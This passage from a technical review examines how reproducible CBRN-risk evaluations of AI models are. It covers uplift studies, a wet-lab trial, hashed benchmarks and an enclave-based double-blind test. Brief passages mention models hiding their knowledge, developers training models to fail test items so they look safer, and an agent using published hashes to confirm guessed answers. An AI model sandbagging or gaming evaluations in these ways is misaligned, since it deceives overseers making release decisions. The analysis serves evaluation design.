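Only the radiological domain met every criterion, but its thresholds for success are also by far the lowest of the four. The 7% threshold for delivery comes from 42 known plots, three of which led to an attack. A score of 23% would have been below the threshold in the chemical and biological domains, so whether a model meets the success criterion depends partly on the history of attacks in that domain. The uplift criterion avoids this problem because it compares plans with other plans from the same domain.

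The written results don't make clear whether the radiological domain met the rule, which requires uplift in both kinds of plan. The summary of results marks the domain as having passed, but the text mentions significant uplift only for plans written from scratch, and the recommendations also refer only to that kind. Technical experts gave radiological plans written from scratch with the model a 28% chance of delivery on average, compared with 17% for revised plans. An outsider would need the underlying scores to confirm that at least one metric passed both tests.

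These results describe the model before mitigation. The developers then added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the content filter, and the paper reports that a retest with the same criteria found the model below the thresholds. It gives no scores or participant numbers for the retest. Some decline was likely even without mitigation, because the researchers singled out the domain with the clearest uplift, much as Meta reported the prompt with the best score. On the assumptions of the invented example, an unchanged model with a true uplift of 1 point would fail to reach significance in two out of three repeats. Testing the original and mitigated models side by side, with new participants for both, would show how much the mitigation achieved.

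*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which Amazon published in January 2026, reports a similar finding. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain, and judged the model below the overall threshold. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring. Neither paper makes clear whether they describe the same study, so neither can be counted as confirmation of the other.

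### People, experts and the model

The score of a plan written with the model varies for at least three reasons. Some participants are more capable than others, the model gives different answers on different occasions, and experts disagree about the result. If k experts score each plan and a group writes m plans, the variance of the group's average score is

(V_participant + V_model + V_expert/k)/m

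If the participants and the model together contribute a variance of 3 and experts contribute 2, the standard error with 45 plans and two experts per plan is √(4/45) ≈ 0.30 points. Doubling the number of experts per plan would reduce it only to 0.28, while doubling the number of participants would reduce it to 0.21. Benchmarks involve a similar choice between more runs and more questions.

Several experts score the same plan, so the design can separate expert disagreement from other sources of variation. However, every participant had different conversations with the model, so the design can't separate variation between participants from variation in the model's answers. A poor plan could reflect a weak participant or an unlucky answer from the model. The revisers each produced two plans, but they had also spent more time on the second.

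The researchers recorded 6,829 conversations with 27,766 prompts. They could estimate part of the model variation by resending some of the opening prompts several times each and having experts score the answers. Later prompts are harder to replay because participants wrote them in response to the model's earlier answers.

The study also cannot estimate how much uplift varies between scenarios within a domain, because it had only one scenario per domain. The 527 participants make the result for each scenario more precise, but a claim about radiological uplift in general rests on one scenario. Adding a second scenario in each domain would support such a claim better than having a second group of participants work on the first.

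Differences in strictness between experts affect the estimates of success more than the measured uplift. If every expert scores plans from all groups, a strict panel lowers all the averages together, so the measured uplift stays about the same. For the biological plans written with the model, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold. Averaging the two would have given 11.1%, which is above the threshold, although the biological domain would still not have met the criterion for material uplift.

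### What an outsider could repeat

The paper gives the recruitment rules, an outline of each scenario, excerpts from the experts' instructions and the decision rule. Another laboratory could use these to run a similar study on a different model. It could not reproduce the original result, because the plans are withheld and the model is an unnamed pre-release version that participants knew only by an alias.

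Withholding the plans is reasonable, but the scores could be shared separately. A table listing each plan's random code, group, domain and individual expert ratings would contain no hazardous text. An outsider could use it to rerun the significance tests, measure expert disagreement and check the radiological result.

It would also help to explain some small discrepancies in the paper. The group sizes in the summary of results add up to 531, but the text gives 527 participants. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but it could mean that the analysis included slightly different people from those counted as eligible. The summary also applies the 70% threshold to the success criterion, whereas the text applies it to the keyword test. A reader who applied 70% to the estimates of success would wrongly conclude that no domain had passed. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational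 experts, which adds up to 78, but its total of 67 is correct if the same 11 people covered both the radiological and nuclear plans.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys also developed a cheaper test in which experts grade the model's answers instead of plans written by people. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 open questions. An unnamed open model refused about 8% of the prompts, and 15 experts scored 942 of its responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

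There was no control group. The developers kept only questions that an ordinary web search could not easily answer, so they treat a good answer as a sign of uplift. This design makes the test much easier to repeat on a new model, but the uplift is inferred, because nobody measured whether a person did better with the answers.

Ackerman and colleagues also handled disagreement differently, discarding any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the experts' median and then taking the median of the rest. Scores of 2, 8 and 8 would produce 8 under this rule, compared with 6 under the averaging used in the plan study, and scores of 2, 2 and 8 would produce 2 instead of 4. The rule is easy to apply and protects against typing errors, but it also discards the score of a lone expert who has noticed a danger that the others missed. The researchers report that discarding scores moved the medians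 by less than 2% in this pilot.

The model's final grade in the pilot was a B+ under the stricter of two thresholds, on a scale where A is the safest grade. The reported grades match the paper's table for converting percentages into letters only if the labels for the two thresholds are swapped. An outsider who applied the table as printed to the same data would give the model about a C.

Other figures in the paper also conflict. Overall, 47.6% of responses exceeded the stricter threshold either on safety or on both accuracy and completeness, but the share in each of the nine categories is between 75.9% and 94.4%. The overall and category figures can't all be right if they measure the same thing. Perhaps the category figures count accuracy without completeness, which an outsider could check in minutes with the experts' scores.

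### A trial measured in the laboratory

Both of these studies rely on experts to judge what would happen if someone followed a plan or an answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what people could do in a laboratory. The 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. About half could use leading models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Instruments measured the results, so expert disagreement had almost no effect on them.

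The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which four of 77 people achieved with the models (5.2%) and five of 76 achieved without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Success was much rarer than expected, and detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same power would take about 350 people per group. A repeat at the original size would therefore probably also find no significant difference, even if the models did double the success rate.

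The other results are more informative. In cell culture, the core task with the most successes, 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, chosen after the data were in, estimated that the models increase success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When few people finish a task, a repeat study would provide more information by measuring partial progress than by counting those who finish.

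In a separate survey conducted before the trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. They overestimated both the success rates and the models' effect. The experts in the Threshold Exceedance study may also have overestimated the chance that a plan would work. If so, comparing their estimates with the frequency of past attacks would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

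### Rules fixed in advance

Researchers who can choose the outcome, the test or the threshold after seeing the results can often find a result that looks significant. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome publicly before participants began, and their detailed analysis plan before anyone on the analysis team knew who was in which group. The people who tested the samples also did not know who was in which group. The researchers assigned participants using random numbers that NIST publishes at fixed times. They named in advance which times they would use, so an outsider can check that nobody chose the groups.

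The researchers still changed two rules during the study. Participants had received too little material to reach the amount of virus required for success, so the researchers lowered that amount to a fifth. They also replaced their planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning the group assignments, so they could not have chosen either one to favour a group. The published analysis code, which comes with instructions for rerunning it, makes these decisions easier to check than a description would.

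Amazon and Nemesys say they too set their criteria before collecting data. A dated registration would let others verify this without revealing anything about the plans. If the details are sensitive, the researchers could give them to a third party in advance.

Without repeating the laboratory trial, outsiders have used its participants' conversations to investigate why the models helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published in November 2026, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In one comparison, a 2026 model gave correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had been wrong, so the trial's result may not hold for newer models.

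### What the experts cost

The Threshold Exceedance study produced about 700 plans. Each plan needed four to six ratings, so the experts had to complete between 2,800 and 4,300 ratings. If each rating took an hour and cost an illustrative $100, the total would be $280,000 to $430,000. The participants also spent about 3,900 hours writing the plans. Repeating the whole study for every new model would be slow and expensive, though an evaluator could limit a repeat to one domain.

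In the bacterial pilot, each of the 15 experts received 200 to 400 responses, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 ratings. At ten minutes each and the same hourly price, the ratings would cost $50,000 to $100,000. Ackerman and colleagues say their method needs far fewer resources than red teaming. The laboratory trial needed few expert ratings but took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, nearly six times as much as the plan study.

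Amazon had already tried a smaller design. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), three experts scored the model's answers to 120 biology prompts under some form of blinding, such as hiding the model's name and the other experts' ratings. The answers were accurate (8.7 out of 10 on average) but less complete (6.6). Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold. The test could not show whether the answers would help anyone because it had no human comparison group.

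The Threshold Exceedance study suggests that AI systems could reduce the cost of grading by giving preliminary scores for experts to validate. Replacing one of the two experts of each kind with an AI system would save about 1,400 expert ratings, minus any needed for extra adjudication. But experts who see the AI's score first may move towards it, which would increase agreement without improving accuracy. They should therefore score each plan before seeing the AI's score.

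An automated grader that gave higher scores to text that sounds like a language model's would inflate the scores of plans written with the model, so the study would show uplift that does not exist. An error that raised every score by the same amount would not change the difference between the groups. An evaluator would therefore have to measure the grader's errors separately for each group.

Experts can also write a rubric that a program applies many times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses this method for 96 advanced biology questions, with three open models voting on whether each answer meets an expert-written rubric. Anyone with the questions and the same three models could repeat the grading cheaply. This method suits questions with a known answer better than attack plans, which can succeed or fail in ways the rubric's writers did not foresee.

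## Hashed test items: Hashmarks and RefusalBench

To repeat a CBRN test, an outsider needs its questions and usually its answer key, but the owner has good reasons not to publish either. Expert questions with correct answers could teach readers the knowledge evaluators worry about. Developers might also train later models on them, perhaps without noticing, and those models could then score well from memory. However, if the owner publishes nothing, nobody else can rerun the test or check that each model got the same questions.

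Hashing partly solves this problem. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The only known practical way to recover the text from the code is to guess a text, hash it and see whether the codes match.

Evaluators use hashes for three purposes. Some of them involve a salt, which is extra data added to a text before hashing.

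| Purpose | What the evaluator hashes | What it lets someone else do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | The correct answer | Find out whether an answer is right without seeing the key |
| Stable identifiers | The item's text or a description of it | Match results for the same item across runs and models |
| Commitments | The item's text and a secret random salt | Confirm later that nobody has changed the item |

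The published codes look alike, so it is easy to assume that a hash made for one purpose also serves another.

### The Hashmarks protocol

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to publish a test on a dangerous topic without publishing the answers. It works like password storage. A website keeps only a hash of each password, hashes whatever the user types at the next login, and compares the two codes. In Bricman's protocol, several experts write the test and an auditor puts it together:

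1. Each expert writes questions with short answers. The expert hashes each answer with a deliberately slow hash function, using the question as salt, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashed answers. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
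3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered and questions on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can then put a question to a model, hash the model's answer together with the question and look for a match.

Neither the auditor nor anyone who downloads the test ever receives the answers in readable form. Because the questions are public, an outside laboratory can run the same test on any model it can use, which a private test does not allow.

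A drawback of hashing is that answers must match character for character. If three experts are asked which metal is liquid at room temperature and answer "mercury", "Mercury" and "Hg", the auditor sees three unrelated codes and discards a good question. Bricman therefore limits the test to questions with a narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical or its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. But the same molecule can be written in SMILES in more than one way. For example, "CCO" and "OCC" both describe ethanol. The experts and every later tester would need to use the same software to convert answers to a standard form, or some correct answers would count as wrong.

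The third step doesn't catch an error if the experts agree on the same wrong answer. An outsider can hash the answer they believe is right, but if it doesn't match, they can't tell whether the answer key is wrong or only spelled differently. The protocol also can't handle written advice, laboratory protocols or agent tasks, so it covers only the simplest CBRN evaluations.

### Guessing the answer

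Multiple-choice questions are also a poor fit for hashing. If a quiz asks which of four planets has the shortest year and publishes a hash of the correct name, a reader can hash all four names and see which one matches, however strong the hash function is.

A longer list of possible answers only delays the attack. Suppose the quiz asks for the name of a garden plant, and the answer is one of 10,000 names in a public catalogue. At one second per try, hashing the whole catalogue takes less than three hours. Bricman suggests slowing argon2id, a hash function designed for passwords, to about a minute per try on one processor core. The catalogue would then take about seven days, but an attacker could split it among 100 cores and finish in under two hours. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per core-hour, the answer would cost about $8.

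Making the hash slower increases computing time for honest testers and attackers by the same factor. A tester hashes one answer per question and run, while an attacker hashes up to 10,000, and no setting changes that ratio. The number of plausible answers matters most, so Bricman asks for obscure ones. The attack remains possible, but the aim is for it to take so much computing time that someone would rather look for the knowledge elsewhere.

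Using the question as salt has the narrower benefit of forcing an attacker to hash the catalogue again for each question, rather than once for the whole quiz. Finding the answers to 500 questions would therefore cost about $4,200 instead of $8. Finding the answer to a single question would still cost $8, because the salt is public.

A language model reduces the number of guesses needed by suggesting the most likely answers first. Bricman acknowledges this attack and has no defence against it beyond slow hashing and salting. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer on each independent attempt, 100 attempts have a 99% chance of including it at least once, and checking them all takes 100 minutes on one core. The user can then identify the right answer because its hash matches the published one.

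Bricman argues that a model that finds the answer in a few guesses must already have had some of the knowledge. That is a fair description of the model, but the user still gains a confirmed answer that the model alone could not give. An agent that can run code could test its own guesses during the evaluation, so testers should keep the hashes out of its reach.

### Other attacks on Hashmarks

Someone could use the hashes to train a model by rewarding it whenever the hash of its answer matches. Bricman replies that a match is all or nothing, which gives the model little information to learn from, and that slow hashing makes each check take a lot of computation. The first point is weaker than in 2023, because developers now routinely train models on tasks where the only feedback is whether the answer was right, although a few hundred questions is still a small training set.

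The published questions could also draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman cites a terrorist group that took up biological weapons after its enemies had repeatedly said how simple they were to produce. One proposed remedy is to hide the sensitive questions among many harmless ones, but this makes the score hard to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% and get all of them right. Another is to release the questions in stages, with the answers to one stage serving as the key to the next. A single misspelled answer could then prevent a model from reaching the rest of the test.

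A model may also hide what it knows. The protocol can't prevent this, but neither can any other test that looks only at answers.

False reports matter most for reproducibility. A developer could claim a low score after getting a high one, or the reverse, and the hashes would not expose it. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, notes of its own hashed files that hashes reveal changes to a release but do not stop someone from inventing a run or using known answers. Bricman concludes that hashmarks are useful only to people who sincerely want to learn about models they have direct access to. This is too pessimistic for released models, since anyone can check the claim by running the public questions again. Outsiders have no such check on an unreleased model, and most release decisions are made at that stage.

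Bricman hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually solve this problem. With such a proof, a developer could show that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model's weights.

### Secret salts and keyed hashes

A salt stops guessing only if it is random and secret. If the owner of the plant quiz picks a random salt r of 32 bytes for each answer m and publishes

c = H(r, m)

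where H is the hash function, an attacker who tries all 10,000 plant names gets nowhere without r. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, far too many to try. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private models, gives the two properties that such a commitment must have. It must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that the owner cannot later find a different text that fits the same c.

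A keyed hash also mixes in a secret, but it uses the same key for many items. Each item therefore gets the same code every time, and the owner can use that code to identify the item in every results file. A fresh random salt would change the code each time the owner published the item, so random salts are better suited to commitments than to identifiers.

Neither method works for a test whose answers anyone can check, because a stranger who can check one answer unaided can check 10,000. The owner can keep the secret and check a limited number of answers on request, but then the test is no longer open. The limit is needed even if the owner reports only the total score because, as Bricman points out, a tester could change one answer, resubmit the set and see whether the total falls.

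An auditor needs both the text and the salt to verify a commitment. With the text alone, the auditor would compute a different code and could not tell whether the owner had changed the item or used an unknown salt. The owner should choose a separate salt for each item and reveal only the salts for the items under audit, so that the other items stay protected if the auditor's copy leaks.

### RefusalBench's identifiers

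*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes to keep track of test items. It measures how often models refuse biology requests, not how capable they are. The main set has 141 public prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group describes the same protein-design task for a benign target, a borderline one and a dual-use one, meaning the work could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

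Each prompt's identifier is a BLAKE2b hash of four values: the task type, the risk tier, the database record that the target came from, and a random seed. Anyone who knows these values can recompute the identifier and confirm which record a prompt belongs to.

The hash behind each identifier does not include the prompt's wording, although Weidener and colleagues call the identifiers "content-derived". In a baking test, for example, an identifier might be a hash of "bread, easy, recipe 12, seed 42". If someone changed the prompt from "Explain how to bake this loaf" to "Explain briefly how to bake this loaf", the identifier would stay the same, even though models might give shorter answers. The researchers value the identifiers for staying the same when the source databases change. But this also means that if a database renamed a protein and someone regenerated the prompts, a prompt could have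 new wording under its old identifier.

The frozen prompt set closes this gap. Before testing any model, the researchers saved all 141 prompts under a label in Git, a version-control system, and an automatic check rejects later edits. Git computes a code for each saved version from the contents of its files, so changing a prompt's wording changes the code. The label is less secure because the repository's owner can move it to another version. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore record the version's code along with the label and the prompt identifiers.

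A private test should not copy these identifiers unchanged. Eight task types, three tiers, 1,000 possible records and 100 possible seeds give only 2.4 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. An outsider could use this to work out which organism or protein each hidden item was about. This doesn't matter for RefusalBench's main set, where the prompts are public, and a keyed hash would prevent it elsewhere.

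### Proving that nobody changed the items

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. They withhold the texts but publish a SHA-256 hash of each, so that a researcher who obtains a prompt through approved channels can verify it. This hash does cover the wording, but it has no secret salt, and the prompts come from templates, which makes them easier to guess than freely written text. Adding a salt would have removed this weakness with almost no extra work.

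*MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics test, makes a fuller commitment. A program generates its 1,200 calculation and error-detection items from a secret key. The developers published one hash that fixes the items' parameters and others that fix the software that words the questions and grades the answers. Without the software hashes, they could have changed the wording while keeping the parameters, a gap that RefusalBench's identifiers leave open.

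If the items leak, the developers can choose a new key and generate another 1,200. For a model scoring near 50%, scores from one run on each set would differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time, even if the items were independent and the two sets were equally hard on average. CBRN evaluators can rarely replace leaked items so easily because they depend on experts for new ones.

A commitment needs a verifiable date because a developer who publishes a hash only on its own website could replace it after seeing the results. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which is about proving model ownership, recommends an independent timestamp as well as a secret random value.

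Other researchers commit to more than the questions. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026), which describes a test of quantum error-correction software, lists a hash for every file that affects a verdict and the version of every software library. Each new list also identifies the one it replaces. The paper adds that such a freeze works only if someone verifies it. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, the researchers accepted a results file only if its dataset hash matched the frozen test and it covered every question. The same rule in a CBRN evaluation would stop a developer from leaving out items on which a model had done alarmingly well.

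A hash commitment can show that an answer key is unchanged, but not that its answers are correct. If the original key says that a spider has six legs, the hash will still match as long as nobody corrects the error. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for the official answer files it uses to test encryption software.

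### Results without the questions

The owner can keep the questions private and still publish a table of results for every run on every item, with a code in place of each question. An outsider can then separate the run-to-run variance from the item variance and find the items with mixed results.

Testing models on the same items makes comparisons between them much more precise. Weidener and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Opus on the same prompts, with 703 matched trials for each pair of versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time. Calculated from these totals alone, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. But the two versions disagreed on only six of the matched trials, three in each direction, and taking the matching into account reduces the standard error to about 0.35 points.

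Both figures treat the trials as independent, although five attempts at one prompt are not. Matching the third attempt by one version with the third by another is also arbitrary. Counting prompts instead of trials avoids both problems. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the majority result changed from an answer to a refusal on 23 prompts and never changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all 23 would go the same way only about one time in four million. The increase in refusals is therefore real, at least for these prompts.

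Results for individual trials are also useful when a paper's definitions are unclear. Weidener and colleagues define their main refusal measure in three ways in different parts of the paper, depending on whether it includes indirect refusals, non-responses or both. The choice makes little difference over the whole benchmark, where the rate is between 30.2% and 31.5% under all three definitions. In a smaller experiment with no system prompt, however, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 15.0% excluding non-responses and 93.3% including them. One of the automated graders had labelled many long technical answers as non-responses. Because the researchers published the trial results, readers can recalculate the rate under either definition without the prompts.

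Anonymised results can reveal a pattern in models' scores but cannot show its cause. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from an old set of deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles fell into three groups when sorted only by which models got them right. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore seemed to depend partly on which animals the models tended to name, not only on their ability to reason. If codes had replaced the questions, an outsider could still have found the three groups but not the reason for them.

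The same applies to faulty items. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the paper calculated the correlation between models' results on each question and their scores on all the others. It was 0.84 for one question and close to zero or negative for two others, on which some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A question like that may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, or it may be about a subject that the rest of the test hardly covers. The scores show which questions to inspect, but someone has to read the questions to find out what is wrong.

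Hashes also hide near copies, because changing one word changes the whole hash. Jin and colleagues could find the near copies among their open questions only because they had the texts. An owner who publishes only hashes should therefore add a group label for items that share a scenario or source, so that outsiders can calculate the right standard error. Outsiders also can't use the hashes to test a new model, because the model needs the text of each item.

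### Releasing item-level data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish every item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Evaluators already have the responses, so publishing the data requires no extra model runs, but someone must still convert the files to a common format, check them and maintain the archive.

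The main objection is that published items will end up in training data. According to the paper, developers can filter out items they know about, and outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspicious scores. It also describes some compromises as acceptable, such as keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers or publishing after a delay.

These methods work well for a mathematics test, but a delay does little for a CBRN test. It no longer matters much whether models have memorised a mathematics test once it is retired, whereas a dangerous answer can remain dangerous long after the test is out of use. Filtering has a similar weakness. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good benchmark design, recommends either marking test files with a unique string that developers can search for, or encrypting the files and publishing the key. Both protect against collection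 by web crawlers, but neither stops a person who wants to read the questions.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five kinds of leakage that can give a model an answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. A private test set prevents only one of them, training on the items themselves. A model may still have learned from the document an item was based on, from later news that settled the answer, or from many items with the same pattern. An agent may also find the answer during the run, so evaluators have to check for this in every run.

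Learning CBRN knowledge from the source document is arguably not contamination. A model that learned a dangerous fact from a published paper can still pass it on to a user, so the test should count it. But training on the test's own questions raises the score without showing that the model has learned the rest of the subject. A developer could also use the questions to train a model to fail or refuse them while it kept closely related knowledge. That would make the model look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a release decision.

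Private tests also have drawbacks. *TRUCE* (2024), which proposes technical methods for private benchmarking, acknowledges that audits designed to keep the questions hidden may miss faults in them, and that secrecy makes access harder for other researchers.

The case for publishing results is therefore much stronger than for publishing questions. A CBRN evaluator could release a table with a keyed code for each item, the model version, the run number, the score, whether the model refused and a label grouping related items. The table would contain no hazardous text, and the labels could be broad enough not to reveal what an item is about. Vetted auditors could read the questions and answers under controlled access, as Jin and colleagues arranged for their gated materials, and check them against commitments made before the test.

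Someone who holds the questions still has to run them on each new model. *MedPhysBench* offers to do this on request and report the overall results. For a dangerous-capability test of an unreleased model, the company may not want to share the model's weights, and the test's owner may not want to share the questions. In that case, they would need something like a secure enclave, a processor that keeps its memory encrypted while it runs the model on the questions.

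## A sealed test of a Google model on private questions

In August 2026, Google and four partner organisations announced a test that kept the model's weights from the evaluators and the evaluators' questions from Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* how they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, inside a secure enclave. They believe this is the first time anyone has protected both a proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark in this way.

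The test had two separate runs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a general safety benchmark by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides.

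Neither set of prompts is specific to CBRN. Some of the AILuminate prompts concern CBRN weapons and explosives, but others are about hate speech, self-harm, cyberattacks and violent crime. They also test whether the model gives a harmful reply, so a model that has the knowledge a CBRN evaluation measures could still do well by refusing.

The partners published their method but no scores. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report. Readers can therefore judge what the method would contribute to a repeat test, but not whether that test would produce the same result.

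### How an enclave works

An evaluator who tests a model through the company's ordinary interface sends the company the questions in readable form, and can't verify the company's promise not to keep them. The alternative is access to the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

Chip makers designed enclaves for a simpler problem, protecting someone who rents a computer from the company that owns it. The processor contains a secret key installed at the factory, and its maker publishes a certificate that authenticates the key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, then destroys that key when the enclave stops. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. This signed list, called an attestation, lets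 the renter check what software is running before sending any data.

The pilot used an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The H100's memory, which holds the weights while the model runs, is not encrypted. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it sits in the same package as the chip (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Encryption protects data moving between the two processors, and a hardware firewall blocks other access.

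A double-blind test also has to protect two users from each other. Suppose two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They could agree on a short program that compares their two numbers, reports who has more and deletes both numbers. Once the signed record shows that the enclave is running this program, each can safely enter a number.

Google and AVERI could not read all of each other's code, because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, and a program checks this when the code is submitted.

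### From launch to shutdown

The full procedure has eight stages:

1. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This proves nothing yet. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs the record of its software. The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the record, provided the chip makers have kept their keys safe. Users must also trust the makers' lowest layers of software, which are closed.
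3. Anyone can rebuild the remaining software from its public source code and compare hashes. If the build is reproducible, the result is identical bit for bit, which proves which source code the enclave is running. Someone still has to read that code, because a flawed program also has a valid hash.
4. Each party checks the record independently. It includes a random number that the party has just chosen, which rules out an old record, and a key that ties the encrypted connection to this particular enclave.
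5. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any grading code. Encryption keeps the uploads secret, but does not show that they are the right weights or good questions.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave runs only code that both have approved. This protects them only if the reviewers are competent and the approved list contains no function that can leak data.
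7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties chose in advance. In the general design, the evaluator receives aggregate scores. These show what the approved code computed, not that its grading was right.
8. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which makes any data left in the encrypted memory unreadable. The parties rely on the approved software not to have saved a copy elsewhere.

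### Where the pilot depended on Google

The pilot departed from this design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. First, AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code or check it against an approved list, because rewriting the code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Second, outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because Google's builds include private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

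An enclave's usual guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and the operator of the verification service. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This accurately describes the intended design, but it was true in the pilot only if Google's uninspected code and services worked as Google said. Google had little to gain by cheating on a small test with no published score. A government with secret questions about weapons would have more reason to want independent proof.

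The hardware's protections can also fail. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, cites several known types of attack, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. The signed record identifies the software version, so users can refuse a version with a known weakness. But few outsiders can look for new weaknesses in the graphics processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's documents give little detail about parts of the system, so the paper's researchers had to work out details from the software.

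### What a second run would show

The method's main contribution to reproducibility is a way to check that software has not changed between two tests, which an evaluator with ordinary access can't do. Two matching signed records would show this for the software they cover.

Scores from an enclave still vary between runs because the software draws tokens at random. In the earlier invented example of 322 items, two single runs of the same model could differ by about 5 points even if their signed records matched exactly. An enclave makes it easier to remove variation from rounding, because the evaluator is the only user and nobody else's requests change the batch size. The two sides could also agree on a fixed batch size and a seed, though Trask and colleagues do not report doing this.

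They also do not give the number of prompts, the sampling settings or the number of runs, and they identify PySyft only as version 0.10.x, which could mean any of several releases. Even someone with the prompts and the weights would not know enough to set up the same test.

### Are these the weights the public uses?

The pilot does not prove that the weights it tested were the ones used in Google's public service. The signed record covers the software, but Google supplied the weights separately, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that they match the public version. A company that wanted a good result could upload a more cautious model under the same name.

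If the enclave also hashed the weights and signed the hash, an evaluator could confirm that two tests used the same model. To confirm that the public service uses that model too, the evaluator would need a signed record from the service with the same hash. Even then, the service could behave differently from the tested model if it added filters or used a different system prompt.

An easier check is to put public questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. If a substitute model would answer 5% of such questions differently, 59 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one difference. The same model can also answer a question differently by chance, so the evaluator would have to repeat the questions on both sides to learn how many differences to expect. The check would miss a model that its owner had altered to change only its answers to weapons questions,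 which is the substitution a CBRN evaluator should worry about most.

### Who can find a mistake

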